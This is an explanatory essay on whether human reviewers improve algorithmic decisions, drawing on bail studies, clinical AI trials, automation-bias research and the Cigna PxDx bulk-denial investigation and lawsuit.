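Laboratory participants have little at stake and usually little expertise. Bail hearings offer evidence from professionals making real decisions. In many American courts, a judge sees an algorithm's estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, and then decides whether to release the defendant before trial.

Judges and algorithms are hard to compare for accuracy because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Lenders face the same problem, since rejected applicants can't default. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this by studying a large mid-Atlantic city whose courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release more of the defendants with any given risk score than strict ones do, so comparing judges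 let the researchers estimate how often all the defendants below a given score would have offended or failed to appear if released. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, choosing those with the lowest scores, so that a judge did not look worse merely for being more lenient.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done as well or better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode it about as often, so neither measure would have identified them.

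Angelova and colleagues also cite a study of hiring in which managers who overrode a test's recommendations more often ended up with worse hires.

The insurer might have a similar mix of reviewers. Suppose nine in ten of them catch 60 percent of the model's errors and wrongly override 2 percent of its correct decisions. If such reviewers handled all 10,000 requests, they would turn the model's 200 errors into 276. Suppose the other tenth catch 90 percent of the errors and wrongly override 0.5 percent of the correct decisions. If all the reviewers were like them, there would be only 69 errors. The department's average would hide the fact that a few reviewers were very good.

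A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 hearings in which chance determined whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. The judge could demand cash bail or release the defendant on a signature, without payment.

Because the hearings were randomly assigned, both groups contained about the same share of defendants who would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature. If the judge released fewer of these defendants on a signature in one group, the judge must have wrongly demanded bail from more of them there. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups' error rates despite the missing outcomes, without knowing either rate exactly.

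In Dane County, showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation did not significantly change the error rate. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 24 percent of hearings when the judge could see it, compared with 30 percent when the judge could not. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, with or without its help, and so did a large language model tested in the judge's place.

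Part of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from the threshold. Angelova and colleagues asked whether the algorithm ranked defendants better than the judges did, and set it to release the same share of defendants as each judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the court received them, and those were harsh. In hearings where the judge did not see the recommendation, the algorithm would have demanded cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judge demanded it in 25 percent. Much of the algorithm's extra error consisted of demanding bail from people who would have caused no trouble. An algorithm that ranks people well can still decide badly if its threshold is wrong. Before concluding that a model needs human reviewers, an organisation should check whether changing the threshold would be enough.

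*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Better algorithms would make little difference if judges kept overriding them as they do now.

### Doctors with and without AI

The most striking recent medical results compare AI with doctors but don't measure how accurate the two are together. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system diagnosed 83.2 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist doctors with access to reference materials diagnosed 36.1 percent. On 325 more ordinary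 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3 percent and the doctors 46.8 percent.

The doctors in the study worked without the system, so the study doesn't show how they would have scored with it. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* adds that difficult cases like these would normally go to specialists, whom the study did not include. It also reports that GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, diagnosed 78.9 percent of the cases on its own with a short prompt, so most of the gap between the system and the doctors came from the underlying model, not from Microsoft's arrangement of agents.

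A Harvard study in *Science* that April was closer to practice because it included real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and at decisions about care. In one case it correctly suspected that a history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, explained the patient's symptoms. These results also compare the AI with doctors.

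Trials that give an AI to some doctors but not others can measure how much it changes their accuracy. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those with only their usual resources scored 74 percent. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* gives a confidence interval for the difference of −4 to 8 points, so the model may have helped a little or done some harm. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with only their usual resources, although access to it had barely helped doctors. In another trial, 92 physicians planned treatment for five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case.

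*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a radiology experiment in which the format of the AI's advice had a large effect on doctors' accuracy. Two of the formats, a standard answer and a list of possible diagnoses, brought gains of 5.0 and 2.5 points, neither of them statistically significant. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial with 70 clinicians, tested a redesigned conversation in which the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis independently and the AI then summarised where they agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 85 percent if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent if they gave their own first, compared with 75 percent using traditional tools. The AI alone scored 90 percent, but its lead over the pairs was not statistically significant.

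*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) has enough detail to apply the break-even condition. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an AI assistant's answer, with passages from its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

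The assistant was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, based on a calculation from the published counts.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician's final answer right** | 577 | 31 |
| **Physician's final answer wrong** | 67 | 61 |

If the physicians are treated as reviewers of the assistant, they caught 31 of its 92 errors (34 percent) and wrongly overrode 67 of its 644 correct answers (10 percent). Together they made 128 errors, far fewer than the 215 the physicians made alone (large augmentation) but more than the 92 the assistant would have made alone (negative synergy).

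When the physicians had been right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases. They lost more accuracy by sticking to wrong answers, which they did 61 times when the assistant was right. Warning them not to trust the AI too much would have made that worse. Chanda and colleagues tested only questions for which the assistant had found enough relevant text in its library, so the assistant might do less well in a clinic.

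*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough test of a recent model. Its updated version includes a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians. The cases came from real requests that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Panels of doctors had already rated thousands of possible actions, so a plan lost points for leaving out something important as well as for recommending something harmful.

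Physicians with AI scored higher than those without it, but lower than many AI systems working alone. On average, they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the model, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than the model did as they had used it. Physicians and the model made different mistakes, so a better way of combining their work could in principle outperform either alone.

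That possibility is harder to realise at the insurer. A doctor can add a blood test from the model's treatment plan to their own without removing anything, but a request for an operation is either approved or refused. If the doctor and the model give different answers, someone has to know which one is right.

The scores below come from different tests and are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
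|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Lowest | Higher | Higher still for many systems |
| Microsoft, journal cases | 36% | Not compared | 83% |
| Microsoft, emergency cases | 47% | Not compared | 80% |

None of these trials tested the insurer's arrangement, in which a doctor approves or changes a decision the model has already made, and none ran for months at the pace of a claims department. There are larger studies of breast screening in ordinary practice, and in the main ones at least one radiologist still read every scan.

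### Information the model lacks

Defenders of human review can reply that a person's main advantage is information the model lacks, and that most of these experiments remove it. A doctor in a trial reads the same few paragraphs as the model, but in a clinic the doctor can see that the patient is limping, ask what they are afraid of and remember how the last treatment went. Similarly, a judge sees the defendant in court, while the algorithm in Dane County worked from age and criminal record, which may be one reason the judge there did better.

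The bail study by Angelova and colleagues tested whether what judges see and hear beyond the record makes their decisions more accurate. They built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the recorded facts. The skilled tenth of judges did better than their imitations, so the information they used beyond the record helped. The other judges did worse than theirs, so the extra information made their decisions less accurate.

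In a survey, the skilled judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court data also showed that the less skilled judges put too much weight on out-of-state addresses and detained more low-risk defendants after a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

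Private information therefore helps only when it is relevant and the reviewer can tell it from noise. The insurer's reviewers may have very little. A doctor who sees only the model's summary has less information than the model, and one who reads the whole file has about the same. To learn more, the doctor would have to phone the surgeon or speak to the patient. If these calls often turned up the same missing fact, such as a failed course of physiotherapy, the insurer could add a question about it to the request form. The model would then receive that fact too, and the doctor would lose the advantage on those cases. Calls would still be useful for facts that the insurer could not anticipate.

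A human final say can also serve purposes other than accuracy. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes the case for giving judges and welfare officials discretion, which is that public policies have conflicting aims and people expect decisions about them to take account of their circumstances. An algorithm can't adapt its rules to a situation its designers did not foresee. A panel that judged only whether a request met the policy's terms would miss cases where a reviewer rightly thought those terms were unfair.

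Green nevertheless rejects the way governments rely on human oversight. In 41 policies on public-sector algorithms, Green found that requirements for human involvement assumed, without testing, that people could do the job, although most research suggested they could not do it reliably. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its proposed oversight works before using an algorithm, and to let the public review that evidence. The insurer could gather its own evidence by sending the specialist panel a random sample of reviewed requests, along with the model's original recommendations. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 model errors, enough to show if reviewers catch almost none of them but not to tell whether they catch 70 percent or 80 percent. It would also contain about 980 correct recommendations, so if reviewers wrongly overrode 2 percent of these, the panel would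 see about 20 such mistakes.

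## Why reviewers accept a model's mistakes

If the panel's sample showed that the insurer's doctors sign nearly all of the model's mistakes, the insurer would next need to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. A refresher course, for example, won't help a doctor who knows how to judge the operation but is tired. Doctors may sign the mistakes for at least five reasons, and each leaves different evidence.

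| Cause | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation bias** | The reviewer trusts an answer because a machine produced it | The reviewer accepts a wrong answer from the model but would question the same answer from a colleague |
| **Anchoring** | The reviewer starts from the answer on the screen and does not move far enough away from it | Any answer that appears first pulls the reviewer towards it, whoever gave it |
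| **Fading attention** | The reviewer's mind drifts during a long stretch without incident | The reviewer catches an error at nine o'clock and misses a similar one at four |
| **Rarity of errors** | The reviewer expects no error and needs strong evidence to believe in one | Even a fresh reviewer misses more errors when there are fewer of them, and also makes fewer wrong overrides |
| **Loss of skill** | The reviewer no longer practises the judgement | The reviewer does worse than before with the model switched off |

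### When accepting the answer is reasonable

Suppose a doctor working alone decides 95 percent of requests correctly, the model decides 98 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 6.8 percent of requests. The model will be right on 4.9 percent of requests where they disagree and the doctor on 1.9 percent, so the model will be right in 72 percent of the disagreements. A doctor who knew only these figures should accept the model's answer even after reaching the opposite conclusion.

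But a doctor who has read the file has information about the patient that these figures do not include. If the model recommends a denial because the patient never tried physiotherapy, but page 40 records three months of it, the model is almost certainly wrong, however accurate it usually is. Accepting the model's recommendation becomes a bias when the doctor fails to look for such evidence or explains it away.

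High agreement with a model does not by itself prove automation bias. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations 95 percent of the time. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier write that a single decision can rarely prove automation bias, since psychologists establish it over many decisions and usually by experiment. They expect courts to rely instead on experts who examine working conditions and evidence such as time stamps that show how long reviewers spent on each decision.

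Some reviewers notice a mistake and approve the decision anyway. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Staff could change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared questions from their superiors. These staff may not have been biased towards the algorithm, and changing their screens would not have helped them.

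### Radiologists and a simulated AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each on a standard scale that helps doctors choose the next step in care. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

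| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is the catch rate, and 100 percent minus the middle column is the false override rate. If these rates held across the 40 mammograms, the very experienced group would have corrected slightly more suggestions than it spoiled. The other two groups would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion.

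*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated. The experiment therefore measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. The researchers also made 30 percent of the later suggestions wrong, and radiologists who used a system with that error rate for months might learn to distrust it.

Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's arteries. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without its help, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without the AI.

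Neither experiment can separate trust in a machine from anchoring, because the readers both saw an answer and knew it came from an AI. The two causes need different remedies. If anchoring is the cause, reviewers should do better when they commit to an answer before seeing the model's. If they trust the machine more than themselves, they may still abandon their own answer when the model's differs.

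### A heart-sound trial with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each.

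The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in testing, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right nine times in the first block of ten recordings, six times in the second, five in the third and never in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, recorded an answer and their confidence in it, and then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Designers call this cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they see the AI's recommendation. The first answers also measured how well people did unaided.

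In the first block, participants averaged 81 percent, less than the 90 percent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. In the second and third blocks they did better than the failing AI but worse than unaided participants. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, they averaged 58 percent.

In the last block, participants who recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's scored 52 percent, against 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer straight away. Their first answers were still about as accurate as at the start. Because the AI was always wrong in that block, anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. Anchoring is unlikely to explain this, since these participants had chosen an answer before they saw the recommendation.

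Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, which dropped only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale over the trial. The figure of 96 percent may have encouraged this. The researchers call the interpretation tentative because they did not design the trial to test it.

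Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. An AI that was really 96 percent accurate would make four or more mistakes in fewer than 1 in 2,000 sets of ten cases, so the second block would have alarmed anyone who knew the right answers. But the published procedure doesn't include telling participants the right answers, and the insurer's doctors don't learn them either.

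All the trial's participants saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. The last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, so their effects can't be separated. The fall from 90 percent to zero within 40 cases was also much faster than most drift. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice, and working doctors have less time than volunteers in a quiet room.

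### Fading attention and rare errors

A reviewer can miss errors without trusting the model or seeing its answer first. The EDPS recounts the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that engineers install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the same operator to check that it is working. The operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning as it runs and can only judge whether its results look acceptable. When the results nearly always look acceptable, the operator's attention drifts. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, was watching a television programme on a phone.

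Rarity is a separate problem because it affects even alert people. Much of the evidence comes from searches of baggage X-rays. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked for an item present in either 2 or 50 percent of images. When the item was rare, they looked at fewer objects in each image, declared the image clear sooner and missed the item more often, but they also raised fewer false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that rarity makes people more reluctant to report a target but does not consistently affect how well they can tell targets from harmless objects.

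Signal detection theory explains how the same ability to spot errors can produce very different catch rates. Suppose a reviewer scores each file by how strongly it suggests that the model was wrong. Scores average two points higher for files with an error than for files without one, and each group has a standard deviation of one point. To make as few mistakes as possible, the reviewer should override the model only if the score is more than N times as likely for a file with an error as for one without, where N is the odds against an error. N is 1 if half the model's decisions are wrong and 49 if 2 percent are wrong, as at the insurer.

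| Share of the model's decisions that are wrong | Factor required | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2% | 49 | 17% | 0.2% |

The reviewers in the two rows are equally perceptive, but the one in the second row lets 83 percent of errors through. On the insurer's 10,000 requests, a reviewer using the first row's standard would correct 168 errors but overturn more than 1,500 correct decisions. A low catch rate therefore does not prove carelessness, because a reviewer with evidence no better than this may have to let most errors through to meet the break-even condition. Doing so is a poor policy only if missed errors matter more than wrong overrides, which they often do when the missed error is a denial of care.

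### Loss of skill

Reviewers can override a model well only if they can do the job themselves, and they may get worse at the job when a model does it for them. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, their doctors used it for some patients but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than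 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so other changes might explain the fall. The later group contained more men, who have adenomas more often, which makes the result more convincing. But Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find, and did not fully describe how patients came to be in each group.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

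| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases after adjustment for differences between patients. However, three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

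Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains the difference between the two studies. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people go back to working alone. That would not help the insurer much, because its doctors would see the model's answer every day and still have to catch its errors. Neither study covers years of use, which might do more lasting damage.

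### Remedies inside the review step

The most popular remedy is to have the model explain its answer, since a bad reason should alert the reviewer to a bad answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations make little difference on average, and they can do harm. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients on paper. When the model's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand, clinicians chose worse treatments. Other research cited by the EDPS found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had money at stake. An explanation helps if checking it is easier than redoing the work. At the insurer, "no record of physiotherapy" tells the doctor which part of the file to check, while "the request does not meet the policy's criteria" gives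 the doctor nothing specific to check.

Having reviewers record their own view before seeing the model's answer failed in the heart-sound trial and did not raise scores in *From Tool to Teammate*. The EDPS still suggests it for decisions that are not urgent, because it can help to detect automation bias. It would create a record of every time a doctor switched to the model's answer, and the insurer's panel could check whether those switches were improvements. Schlicker and colleagues say that judging independently may also preserve skill, but takes extra time per case.

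Training has at best a partial effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them were offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3 percent on average and the others 84.9 percent, and the difference after adjustment was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Because everyone had taken the course, we can't tell from the trial whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The EDPS cites research in which people who met the system's actual failures during training relied on it less blindly afterwards,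 so the insurer might do better to train its doctors on the model's past mistakes than to lecture them about bias.

The EU's AI Act also relies on awareness. Developers of high-risk systems must enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that developers will treat this as a duty to print a warning. They argue that the Act should require measures that reduce the bias, and that deployers should share the responsibility because reviewers' tiredness, workload and training depend on them.

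They also warn that such measures could make people discount good advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026) shows how this can happen. The AI assigned a high probability to every case of severe heart valve narrowing among 200 ultrasound scans. Five cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6 percent of severe cases on their own and did only slightly better with the AI's help, because they kept making the same errors on the less obvious cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found 10 that described clinicians relying too much on AI and others that described clinicians dismissing its alerts or losing trust in it after a few mistakes.

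Reviewers need a signal of which answers to doubt, and the evidence for such signals is encouraging. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

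The traffic light probably mattered more than the general figure, although the trial tested them only together. In the heart-sound trial, a general figure of 96 percent may have made matters worse. The traffic light was based on the average rating of three models from other families rather than on ChatGPT's own confidence, which may explain why it worked when ordinary confidence displays had made little difference. It will fail when the other models share ChatGPT's mistake, since the reviewer then sees a green light beside a wrong answer.

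To keep screeners alert, airports use threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners straight away when they have spotted one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback that real threats almost never provide. The software also measures each screener's performance, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. The same paper reports that test images scattered through a search help people find real rare targets.

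The insurer could plant four wrong recommendations among each doctor's 36 daily files. It could take them from errors the panel has already found, change the patients' details and make sure no letter goes out. About 13 percent of the recommendations each doctor saw would then be wrong, instead of 2 percent. The test cases would take up 11 percent of their reviewing time. After 20 working days, the insurer would have 80 results for each doctor, enough to measure an 80 percent catch rate to within about 9 points. The real files from the same month would contain only about 13 errors.

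Planted cases help a doctor catch more errors, but they don't make the doctor better at telling errors from correct decisions, so wrong overrides also increase. In the detection model above, a reviewer who adjusted fully to the new share of errors would catch 52 percent of them instead of 17 percent, but would also wrongly override 2.5 percent of correct decisions instead of 0.2 percent. Over 10,000 real requests, missed errors and wrong overrides together would rise from about 180 to about 340. If a missed error does four times as much harm as a wrong override, total harm would still fall slightly, from about 680 units to 630. The insurer should therefore plant mainly wrong denials, where a missed error does the most harm.

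*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* found that people who learned the result of every search became even more reluctant to report rare targets than people who got no feedback, probably because they learned from the many results with no target how rare targets are. If the insurer told its doctors after each file whether the model had been right, they would hear that it had been right 98 times in 100. The insurer would do better to give feedback only on planted cases and real errors. But planted cases come from mistakes the insurer already knows about, so a doctor could catch all of them and still miss a kind of error that nobody has noticed yet.

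## How many decisions a person can review

Planted errors and warning lights help only if doctors have time to open the file. At ten minutes each, the insurer's 10,000 daily requests take about 1,667 hours to review. If each reviewer completes 36 requests a day, the insurer needs 278 reviewers working every day, plus cover for holidays and illness.

Suppose the insurer employs 20 doctors as reviewers. Each gets 500 requests a day and has 43 seconds per request, enough to read the recommendation and perhaps the opening of the surgeon's letter. If these hurried reviewers catch only 20 percent of the model's errors, instead of the 80 percent that careful reviewers catch, and still wrongly change 1 percent of its correct decisions, they correct 40 errors and add 98. The day's total is then 258 errors, compared with 200 if the model decided alone.

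Review starts to help somewhere between 20 and 278 reviewers. The table assumes that the catch rate rises linearly with the time spent on each file, and that the false override rate stays at 1 percent.

| Reviewers | Time per request | Catch rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 200 |
| 20 | 43 seconds | 20% | 258 |
| 145 | About 5 minutes | 49% | 200 |
| 278 | 10 minutes | 80% | 138 |

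With 145 reviewers, the insurer pays for half of a full department and makes as many errors as it would with no reviewers. This assumes that the catch rate rises in a straight line with review time, which is a guess. The rate might rise quickly in the first two minutes if most errors show on the first page of a file, or barely change until the reviewer reaches page 40.

A doctor with 43 seconds might also override less, stepping in only when something looks badly wrong. If doctors then wrongly overrode 0.2 percent of correct decisions instead of 1 percent, the day's total would be 180 errors, slightly fewer than with no review. But doctors would still have signed 160 of the model's 200 errors.

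### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-known case of doctors signing decisions at very high volume comes from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published an investigation with The Capitol Forum into PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a Cigna system that handles bills for treatment patients have already had. Each bill carries a procedure code and a diagnosis code, and Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it considers each procedure medically necessary. If the two codes match an entry on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the software proposes a denial. Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, sign these denials in batches.

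Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes each, the denials would have taken 50,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. At 36 a day, that would have been more than 13 years of work. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors did not see patients' records, and a former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

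The system made sense financially only because the review was so quick. A nurse and then a medical director normally reviewed a claim before Cigna denied it, which former executives said could cost a few hundred dollars. It was cheaper to pay small bills without review. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the development of PxDx, said that having doctors review each denial would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more of them. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It had been paying every claim for the test, and its officials estimated in a presentation that PxDx would deny 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The saving was roughly $135 per denial, less than the cost of an ordinary review. Cigna added the test, although the officials had also acknowledged a "negative customer experience" and possible extra costs for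 patients.

Cigna disputes much of this picture. In a July 2023 statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software, without AI or an algorithm, that speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that PxDx denials were less than 1 percent of its claims, that nobody went without care, because patients had already had the treatment, and that providers in its network should not bill the patient. In a longer account, Cigna adds that it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims that go through PxDx, that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code, and that the savings go to employers and other clients.

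In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Even by this account, the doctors worked mainly from material the software had already compared, so a director who spent a full minute on the two codes would mostly have repeated the software's check.

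Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, was one of the patients affected. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and, seven months after the test, decided that it had been necessary.

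RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* objects that ProPublica did not report which diagnosis codes the doctor had submitted, and notes that Medicare and many other insurers have similar rules linking tests to diagnoses. The software may therefore have applied its rule correctly to a badly coded bill, but nobody could discover the bad coding from the codes alone. The outside reviewer reached a different answer by reading the record, which takes ten minutes.

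No published figure shows how many PxDx denials were wrong. The chair of a US House committee noted that about 80 percent of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned, but ProPublica reported that those were refusals to approve procedures in advance. Appeals would reveal little about PxDx anyway, because Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, which would leave 285,000 of 300,000 denials without further review.

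### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023 in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. They said that their health plans had promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and that Cigna had left the decision to PxDx. Cigna replied that it had kept the promise because medical directors used the system.

Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reply in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), issued on March 31. Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd found that this conflicted with the plain language of the plan, even assuming the plan gave Cigna discretion to interpret its terms. The patients could therefore proceed with their claim that Cigna had breached its duty to them as the plan's administrator.

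According to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), Drozd also allowed a claim based on a California statute that lets only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional deny care as medically unnecessary.

Cigna won on other points. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, could not pursue the claims about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their bills and they had none to the contrary. A judge at this stage decides only whether a claim is plausible, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Drozd took the patients' main allegations as true, and no court has yet determined what the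 medical directors looked at or for how long.

On October 30, 2026, the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million Cigna members, arguing that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the case, as Hoff (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. Under the timetable both sides proposed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna has until January 11, 2027 to oppose the request.

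Cigna's main objection in the 2025 filing is that the reasons for a denial differ by service and by claim, so a court cannot judge them all together. If the claims differ that much, it is hard to see how a doctor could judge them 50 at a time. Cigna's best answer is that the codes already capture every difference that matters, and the class action may test whether they do.

### Agents that ask before they act

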